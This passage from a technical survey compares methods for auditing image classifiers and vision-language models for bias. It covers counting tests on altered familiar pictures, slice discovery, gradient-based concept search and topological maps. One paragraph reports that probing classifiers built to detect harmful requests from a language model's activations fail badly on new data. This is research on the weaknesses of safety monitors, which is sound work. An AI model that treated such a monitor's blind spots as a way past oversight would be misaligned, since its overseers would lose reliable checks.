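The researchers asked every question twice with the pictures swapped, and kept a comparison only if the model chose the same person both times. They discarded 19.2% of comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer. Requiring the same choice both times removes the effect of order, but it also removes cases where the model has no firm preference, so the remaining preferences look stronger. As in the sampling chains, consistent choices can also exaggerate small preferences.

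### Familiar pictures with one thing changed

A different kind of bias appears when a model answers from what it knows about a subject instead of from the picture. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, changed familiar images in small ways, such as adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo, and asked models to count. The test has 464 different images, each at three sizes, for a total of 1,392. The images cover animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids.

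Five leading models of the time answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly. On the test images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. The average includes the optical illusions, where the questions are yes-or-no and guessing gives 50%. Without the illusions, average accuracy was about 11%, and on animals it was 2.12%.

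The legs were easy enough to see, since people who viewed the altered animals for two seconds counted them correctly 93.75% of the time. Repeating the test five times with two of the models changed their average accuracy by less than a percentage point, and the failure occurred in models from three companies. This is good evidence that the failure recurs, arguably better than retraining one model would give.

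The cause of a bias is harder to establish. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from images, accuracy rose by 21 points and familiar answers fell by 41, so about half of the lost familiar answers were replaced by other mistakes. They conclude that the background triggers the bias, but removing it also simplifies the picture, and for animals it meant cropping to the part with the legs. A control edit would simplify the picture as much but leave the subject recognizable.

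Every altered animal had exactly one extra leg, so a model that simply counts badly could also produce many familiar answers. If it misses one leg on a five-legged dog, it answers four. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) object in *CounterCount* that earlier tests mix bias with the difficulty of counting. Their test uses mostly small numbers and larger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads. It has 554 pairs of original and altered pictures, and people were right on 98.9% of the originals and 97.5% of the altered pictures.

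| Test | Models | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Average of five | 100% | 17% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 | 92% | 50% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 48% |

The drop is smaller in the newer test but still large. The models chose among four answers, so if they picked wrong answers at random, a third of their mistakes would match the familiar count. In fact, 77% of their mistakes matched it. Models also gave the familiar count more often when a part was missing (64–67% of answers) than when there were extra parts (22–36%).

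Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything in the picture except the counted parts, which makes the subject harder to recognize. This raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, and warning the models that some pictures had been altered raised it by the same amount. The main results come from models with extended reasoning turned off, but turning it on in four open models added just 3.8 points.

In both tests, naming the subject made little or no difference to accuracy on photographs. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names with general words and saw almost no change. Vo and colleagues found that using names such as "Sudoku" in the question lowered accuracy by 4.75 points on average in two models, but most of that drop came from chess pieces, where accuracy fell by 17.5 points, and accuracy for animals didn't change.

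GPT-5, released after the original experiments, scored 30.72% on the test by Vo and colleagues, with 84.72% on chess pieces and 4.76% on animals. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), it counted correctly in 93.2% of original pictures and 15.1% of altered ones. On a set of industrial pictures in the same benchmark, however, its accuracy was higher after the alteration (85.1%) than before (72.6%). The tendency to give familiar answers is therefore widespread, but it doesn't extend to every kind of picture.

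### Bias in the data, the model or the method

A recovered pattern can come from the training data, from what the model learned, or from the tools used to probe the model, such as an image editor. Each source needs a different remedy. For example, collecting better data won't help if the image editor caused the pattern.

To rule out a bias in the data, an auditor has to compare a feature's frequency across classes, not just within one. The basketball training pictures showed Black and white people about equally often, but Stock and Cissé suggest that Black people may have been rarer in the other classes. Suppose that 53% of basketball pictures include a Black person but only 5% of other pictures do. Seeing a Black person then multiplies the odds of "basketball" by more than ten, even though the basketball class is balanced. If the data do contain such a link, an auditor still needs an intervention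 to show that the model uses it, and has to retrain the model on data without the link to show that the link caused the response.

Researchers can try to find which part of a model is responsible for a bias. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the image encoder in a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. The classifier was 95.26% accurate, while the full model was 49.71% accurate, about chance, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the model's language component overrides what its image encoder detects.

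The simple classifier could have learned to detect traces of editing instead of legs, because an image generator made the five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones. Running the four-legged pictures through the same editor without adding a leg would control for this. The full model also told four plain rectangles from five only 65.52% of the time, although no familiar subject was involved, so part of its failure on animals is probably due to weak counting.

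The probing method can add its own biases. Hirota (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, argues that spurious features in test images distort measurements of gender bias. Using generated images doesn't automatically solve this problem. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) notes earlier findings that image generators produce too many light-skinned, young and conventionally attractive faces. If an editor makes a face younger or more attractive while changing its race, a model's response to age or attractiveness will look like a response to race. Raters can check for this by judging the age and attractiveness of every version without knowing the purpose of the test.

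Another check is to repeat the test with images from a different editor or generator. Chen, Huang and colleagues repeated their multiple-choice questions with other image editors and found broadly similar differences between groups, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one editor caused them. Vo and colleagues found that models did no better on pictures from their own company's generator. Neither check rules out a fault that all the generators share.

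### Who decides that a feature is illegitimate

An experiment can show that a model uses a feature, but not that it shouldn't. For the follicle images, biologists could say that size was the wrong cue because they had a definition based on cells. There is no such definition of a friendly face. Hausladen and colleagues explicitly define a neutral model as one that associates a word such as "CEO" equally with men and women. They add that this differs from the real proportions, since men run most large US firms. Someone building an image search might want results that match those proportions, or equal numbers, or something else, so whether a measured association counts as a bias depends on the standard they choose.

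The law settles some cases by protecting attributes such as race, gender and age, at least for decisions like hiring, but it doesn't settle what to do about a smile or a jersey that is more common in one group. The people who run the system and the people it classifies may also disagree, and measuring a flip rate can't resolve their disagreement.

Relying on prior knowledge is also sometimes sensible. Suppose that one dog in 10,000 has five legs, and that a model misreads a four-legged dog as five-legged 1% of the time. Only about 1% of its five-leg readings are then correct, so "four" is the better answer. This defence is weaker when the picture is clear, as it was for the people who counted almost perfectly. It also depends on the task. A model that captions holiday photographs loses little by assuming that dogs have four legs, but a model that inspects products for missing parts is useless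 if it reports the expected number.

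## Comparing the methods with each other and with searches through real data

Before testing a suspected feature, an auditor has to find one to suspect, and the probing methods can give different impressions of the same classifier. A toy classifier with two features shows why. Let s be the strength of a shape that should determine the label, and t the strength of a tag that shouldn't. Zero is the average for each feature, so both can be negative. The logit is

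o = s + 3t,

which gives the tag three times the weight of the shape.

### One classifier, four methods

| Method | Set-up | Result, as (s, t) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise averaging | Independent Gaussian noise with σ = 1 | Average difference of (0.50, 1.51) |
| Highest score | Both features limited to between −1 and 1 | Input at (1, 1) |
| Smallest flip | Start from a clear shape with an average tag, at (2, 0) | Change of (−0.2, −0.6) |
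| Boundary samples | Shape varies with σ = 1, tag with σ = 0.01 | Inputs close to (0, 0) |

Noise averaging and the smallest flip both show the tag's greater weight, because each result contains three times as much tag as shape. The highest-scoring input does not show it, because each feature has reached its own limit. If the prober instead limits the picture's overall length to 1, the highest-scoring input is (0.32, 0.95), which shows the true ratio.

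The boundary samples never show the tag. Every point on the boundary satisfies s = −3t, so if the tag hardly varies, the shape can't vary much either, and all the samples look like average pictures. If the tag varied as much as the shape, the samples would spread out along the boundary, and a prober could easily notice that a strong shape always came with a negative tag a third as large.

A prior this narrow would also hide the tag in the other methods' results. Noise averaging would return about (1.60, 0.0005). Dividing each entry by the variance of its feature would restore the three-to-one ratio, but the prober would need about 7,000 noise images for the tag's entry to be two standard errors above zero. The smallest flip from (2, 0), made with a generator that can't change the tag, would be (−2, 0), so only the shape would seem to matter.

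Noise averaging and the smallest flip agree in the table only because the classifier is linear. Suppose the tag multiplies the evidence from the shape, so that o = s + 3st. A stronger tag then raises the logit when the shape is positive and lowers it when the shape is negative. These effects cancel over many noise images, so noise averaging returns about (0.42, 0), which gives the tag no weight. The smallest flip from (2, 0) is about (0, −0.33), which changes only the tag.

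Anyone probing a classifier should first check that the input prior varies the features that might matter, and then use at least two methods with different weaknesses. Noise averaging works best for a feature that stays in one place and has the same effect in every picture. Finding the smallest change that flips the classifier's decision can also reveal an effect that depends on the rest of the picture, but each result describes only one starting point. A highest-scoring input can suggest features to test but gives little information about their relative weights. Sampling is best for seeing how varied a classifier's mistakes are, if the generator can produce pictures that cause them.

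### Grouping a classifier's errors

An auditor with labelled examples can also search for biases without constructing any inputs, by looking for patterns in the examples that the classifier gets wrong. Slice discovery is the search for groups of examples, called slices, that share a property and have unusually many errors. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some of these models rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often make mistakes on patients without one. If the dataset doesn't record who has a drain, an auditor can't simply compare the two groups.

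Domino, their method, first uses CLIP or a similar model to turn each example into an embedding. It then sorts the examples into slices by maximizing

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ|j) · P(yᵢ|j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ|j)^γ,

where zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ its true label, ŷᵢ the classifier's answer, and j a slice. A small γ favours slices whose members look alike, and a large one favours slices whose members share the same kind of mistake. Finally, Domino averages the embeddings in each slice, subtracts the average for the most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result.

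In tests with known slices, Domino found 36% of them. For slices caused by a misleading correlation in natural images, however, the much simpler method of sorting examples by their true label and the classifier's answer did better. This is plausible because if one cue, such as a water background, causes most of the mistakes, the landbirds misclassified as waterbirds will mostly be landbirds on water.

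People still have to work out what the pictures in a slice have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this, using a network that reports which objects appear in a photograph. Fifteen computer science students saw groups of 20 photographs chosen by Domino, by a similar method called PlaneSpot, or at random from the network's errors. The students described the kind of picture they thought caused errors. The researchers then collected other photographs that fit each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object.

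By this measure, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The calculation appears to treat all 136 descriptions as independent, although they came from 15 people and 60 slices, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Descriptions that fit more of the 20 photographs were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fit at least 15, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods select the failures within a group and leave out the successes. Suppose that a network misses the train in 30% of all train photographs and also in 30% of those taken at night. Among 200 night photographs there would be 60 misses, more than enough to fill a display of 20.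 Someone who saw only that display could blame the darkness, even though the network misses the train just as often in other train photographs.

The remedy is to measure accuracy on all the examples that fit the description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that tries to collect every example matching a stated criterion. More than one person may also need to inspect each slice. Three students described each Domino and PlaneSpot slice, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only a quarter of the slices.

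*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with descriptions instead of groups. A language model proposes conditions such as "bicycle at night", and a vision-language model scores how well each part of a picture fits them. A condition counts as a real weakness if errors become more common as the fit improves. That requirement is sensible, but the main version of the test measures slopes over short stretches of the ranked examples, some with as few as five, and keeps the steepest. One or two chance errors can make such a slope steep, and choosing the steepest of many makes a false alarm more likely. A second version requires a strong and significant rank correlation, which should produce fewer false alarms.

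The automatic descriptions can also mislead. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) examines a slice of women whom a classifier had labelled as men. Domino produced the description "man", which repeats the mistake without explaining it, and another tool produced "native". Konforti and colleagues avoid separate description tools by using a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named properties of a picture and then computes the label from those properties alone. They can therefore trace each error to a property the network got wrong or a combination of properties it handled badly.

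In one slice, the network had labelled landbirds as waterbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. The network still classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the familiar explanation that it relies on the background was incomplete. However, the method needs a specially built network and a list of properties that includes the relevant ones.

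Slice discovery also works on text. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that classify toxic language. A person labels a limited number of examples to guide the search.

### Using gradients from misclassified pictures

Slice discovery returns groups of examples, and the auditor still has to work out which feature caused the errors. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for that feature inside the network by asking what would correct each error. If a classifier labels a landbird "waterbird", the evidence from the bird itself should still be in the picture, so what is missing is more likely to be the usual land background. If it labels a waterbird "landbird", a land background is a likely cause.

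To test this for the landbird class, they take the following steps:

1. Cut the pictures that the classifier labels "landbird" into patches, and express the network's activations for the patches as mixtures of ten recurring patterns, called concepts. One might be vegetation and another a bird's head.
2. For each misclassified picture, change its activations a in the direction that reduces the error, using a' = a − d∇L(a), where L is the loss for the correct label and d the step size. The network's weights don't change.
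3. Record which concepts switch on or off. A concept's bias score is the average of two rates: how often it switches on for landbirds that the classifier missed, and how often it switches off for waterbirds that the classifier labelled "landbird". Switches in the opposite direction count against it.

The search needs one backward pass through the network for each error. Concepts with a score above 0.55 mostly showed background. When Vitry and colleagues removed these concepts from the activations, the classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts instead gave 43.7%, which is good evidence that the search had found something the classifier used.

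The result for a blond-hair classifier is less convincing. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but random removal gave 45.4% with a reported uncertainty of 17.9 points. The concepts also corresponded only weakly to gender, the known misleading cue, and seemed to show hair length and shape. Vitry and colleagues explain that gender affects the whole face, while their concepts come from small patches.

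A high score doesn't prove that a concept is improper. The activations come from just before the network's final linear stage, where the gradient in a two-class classifier points along the same line for every picture. The score therefore depends on how much weight the classifier gives a concept and on whether the concept was already active in the misclassified pictures. If branches hide the beak in many of the misclassified landbirds, "beak" could also get a high score. Vitry and colleagues chose the 0.55 cutoff by comparing scores with known backgrounds, which an auditor looking for an unknown bias couldn't do.

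### Maps of a classifier's predictions

Methods that start from errors miss any fault that the dataset counts as a correct answer. In *Topological structure of complex predictions*, Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022) instead draw a map of all the predictions. They start with the classifier's confidences for many examples, and with links between similar examples. For photographs, they link each picture to the five with the most similar internal activations, then smooth the confidences along the links.

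Next, they find the class whose confidence varies most and divide the pictures into a high and a low half, with a small overlap. They divide each half again, using the class whose confidence now varies most, until the groups are small. Pictures within a group must be connected by links. Each group becomes a dot on the map, coloured by predicted class, and a line joins any two dots that share a picture. The real pictures near a decision boundary are found where colours meet.

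Liu and colleagues tried this on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Among the "gas pump" predictions, they used the map to find seven pictures labelled "cassette player" that actually showed cars. They conjecture that the pictures came from sale listings that mentioned the car's cassette player. According to the research paper, the labels were wrong, but *The mind's eye of a neural network system*, Purdue University's news article about the work, presents the mismatch as the network's mistake.

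Liu and colleagues then trained 100 classifiers. On average, each classifier's predictions differed from the dataset's labels on only 1.3 of the seven pictures, so a list of errors would have left out most of them. Yet in every map, at least four of the seven were close together and had neighbours from another class, and this was true of all seven in 74 maps. None of 10,000 random groups of seven pictures met the same criteria.

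This stability is limited evidence for the method. The classifiers appear to have differed only in their last layer, while the links between pictures came from the layer before it, so the links were probably the same every time. Comparing the pictures with random groups is also an easy test, since seven pictures of cars would be close together on most maps. The pictures stayed in one place, but the experiment didn't measure how often a person who didn't know about them would notice them. The method also has eight settings, and someone has to search the map for interesting regions.

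A map can also reveal a problem with the classes themselves. In a collection of Amazon products, "Routers" overlapped with "Networking Products", and a second type of network also confused the two. A router is a networking product, so a better classifier would not help much.

### What real examples and constructed inputs each miss

Searches through real data can find only what the data contain. Suppose the toy classifier's test set has only two kinds of picture, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the shape and the tag always agree. The classifier makes no mistakes on them, so there are no errors for slice discovery or the gradient search to use. A map would show two well-separated groups. But the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer for (1, 1) is (−0.4, −1.2), which is mostly in the tag, so a single picture is enough to reveal that the classifier relies on it.

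Now suppose that 1% of the pictures have a clear shape and no tag, at (1, −1). Their logit is −2, so the classifier gets them all wrong. An auditor would need about 1,570 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least ten such errors, and more if other kinds of error were mixed in. The gradient search has the same limitation. Vitry and colleagues suggest using difficult or unusual test pictures when a classifier makes few errors.

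Finding no bad slices is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is sound, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that Domino could give users a false sense of security. They also say that biases in the embeddings might make some groups harder to find. If the embeddings barely distinguish two groups of people, Domino can't easily separate them into slices.

Constructed inputs can't show how often a fault occurs or whom it affects. The smallest change that flips the toy classifier's answer shows that it responds to tags, but not whether untagged pictures make up 1% or 40% of what a hospital sends it. Constructed inputs also can't easily reveal wrong labels. An ideal "cassette player" might include part of a car, but the prober would have to return to the training pictures to find out why.

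Real examples are also better for finding ordinary-looking inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Konforti and colleagues found a slice of handwritten 3s that a network consistently misclassified as 2s. Noise averaging would blend these 3s with all the others, and a highest-scoring 3 would probably be one that the network recognizes easily.

An auditor can use each kind of search to check the other. If a recovered pattern suggests a tag, the auditor can collect real pictures with and without the tag and compare the error rates. Johnson and colleagues checked the students' descriptions in a similar way, using CLIP to rank photographs by similarity to each description and keeping up to 40 that matched. If a slice of real data looks suspicious, the auditor can run an intervention test that adds or removes the feature its examples share.

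### Probing classifiers are something else

In research on neural networks, "probing" often means training a separate classifier to predict a property, usually a linguistic one, from a network's internal activations (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021). The earlier tests on BERT used probes of this kind for film reviews and parts of speech. These probes test whether information is present inside a network, whereas the methods compared here look for inputs or features that affect a classifier's answers.

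A network can contain information that it doesn't use. Suppose that the toy network's activations include s, t and the brightness of the picture's border, and that its logit is still s + 3t. A probing classifier could read the brightness perfectly, although changing the brightness would never change the network's answer. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that a large probing classifier may learn the task by itself, so its success may reveal little about how easily the information can be read from the network.

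A probing classifier can also learn shortcuts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probing classifiers that detect harmful requests from a language model's activations. One, trained on the activations of Gemma-3-4b-it, scored 99.6% on data like its training data but 29.5% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. It had probably learned something about the wording of its training examples. An auditor could look for such a shortcut by applying the methods compared here to the probing classifier itself.

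Joung, Lee and Choi (2025) combine the two kinds of probing in *Probing Network Decisions*. They train a small network, the prober, to predict from a classifier's activations whether the classifier's answer is right. They then use a generator to edit a picture until the prober predicts a correct answer, and the edit suggests what caused the classifier's error. This doesn't require the picture's true label.

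The edits are only as reliable as the prober. On clothing pictures, it predicted whether the classifier was right with 92.30% accuracy. Always predicting "correct" would have scored 92.86%, because the classifier makes few mistakes. Still, given one wrong answer and one right answer, the prober rated the wrong one as riskier about 86% of the time. Joung and colleagues found that it mainly tracks the classifier's uncertainty, so it may miss the confident mistakes that a strong bias can cause.

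### The methods side by side

The query counts in the table are typical of the experiments and examples described here, and they vary with input size and the precision required. For methods that use real data, the input prior is the collection of examples.

| Method | Access needed | Typical number of queries | Input prior | What it recovers | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise averaging | Hard labels | About 10,000 for small digits, millions for photographs | White or structured noise | An average pattern for each class | Blurs features that move, and cancels some that interact |
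| Sampling at a chosen confidence | Scores; gradients help | 500–2,000 samples, each taking one or more queries | A generator's images | Varied inputs with that confidence | Misses features that the generator doesn't vary |
| Chains of choices | Choices between two inputs | 500–2,000 choices per chain | The range of the generator or sliders | Inputs that fit a description | Makes a consistent chooser's preferences look stronger |
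| Activation maximization | Gradients, or scores for an evolutionary search | Hundreds of gradient steps, or thousands of generations | Smoothness penalties or a generator | One extreme input | Hides the relative weights of features |
| Smallest flip | Gradients, or hard labels for bisection | A few gradient steps, or 10–20 labels along one line | The surroundings of one real input, or a generator's edits | A nearby input with another label | Returns one of many equally small changes |
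| Slice discovery | Hard labels from the model, and true labels | One per example | A labelled dataset | Groups of similar errors | Makes a group look worse by selecting its failures |
| Gradient search for concepts | Activations and gradients, and true labels | One pass per picture or patch, plus one backward pass per error | A labelled dataset | Internal patterns that would correct errors | Can mistake proper evidence for a bias |
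| Topological map | Scores, and a measure of similarity | One per example | A large collection of examples | Groups of similar predictions and the places where classes meet | Can present ordinary visual similarity as a finding |
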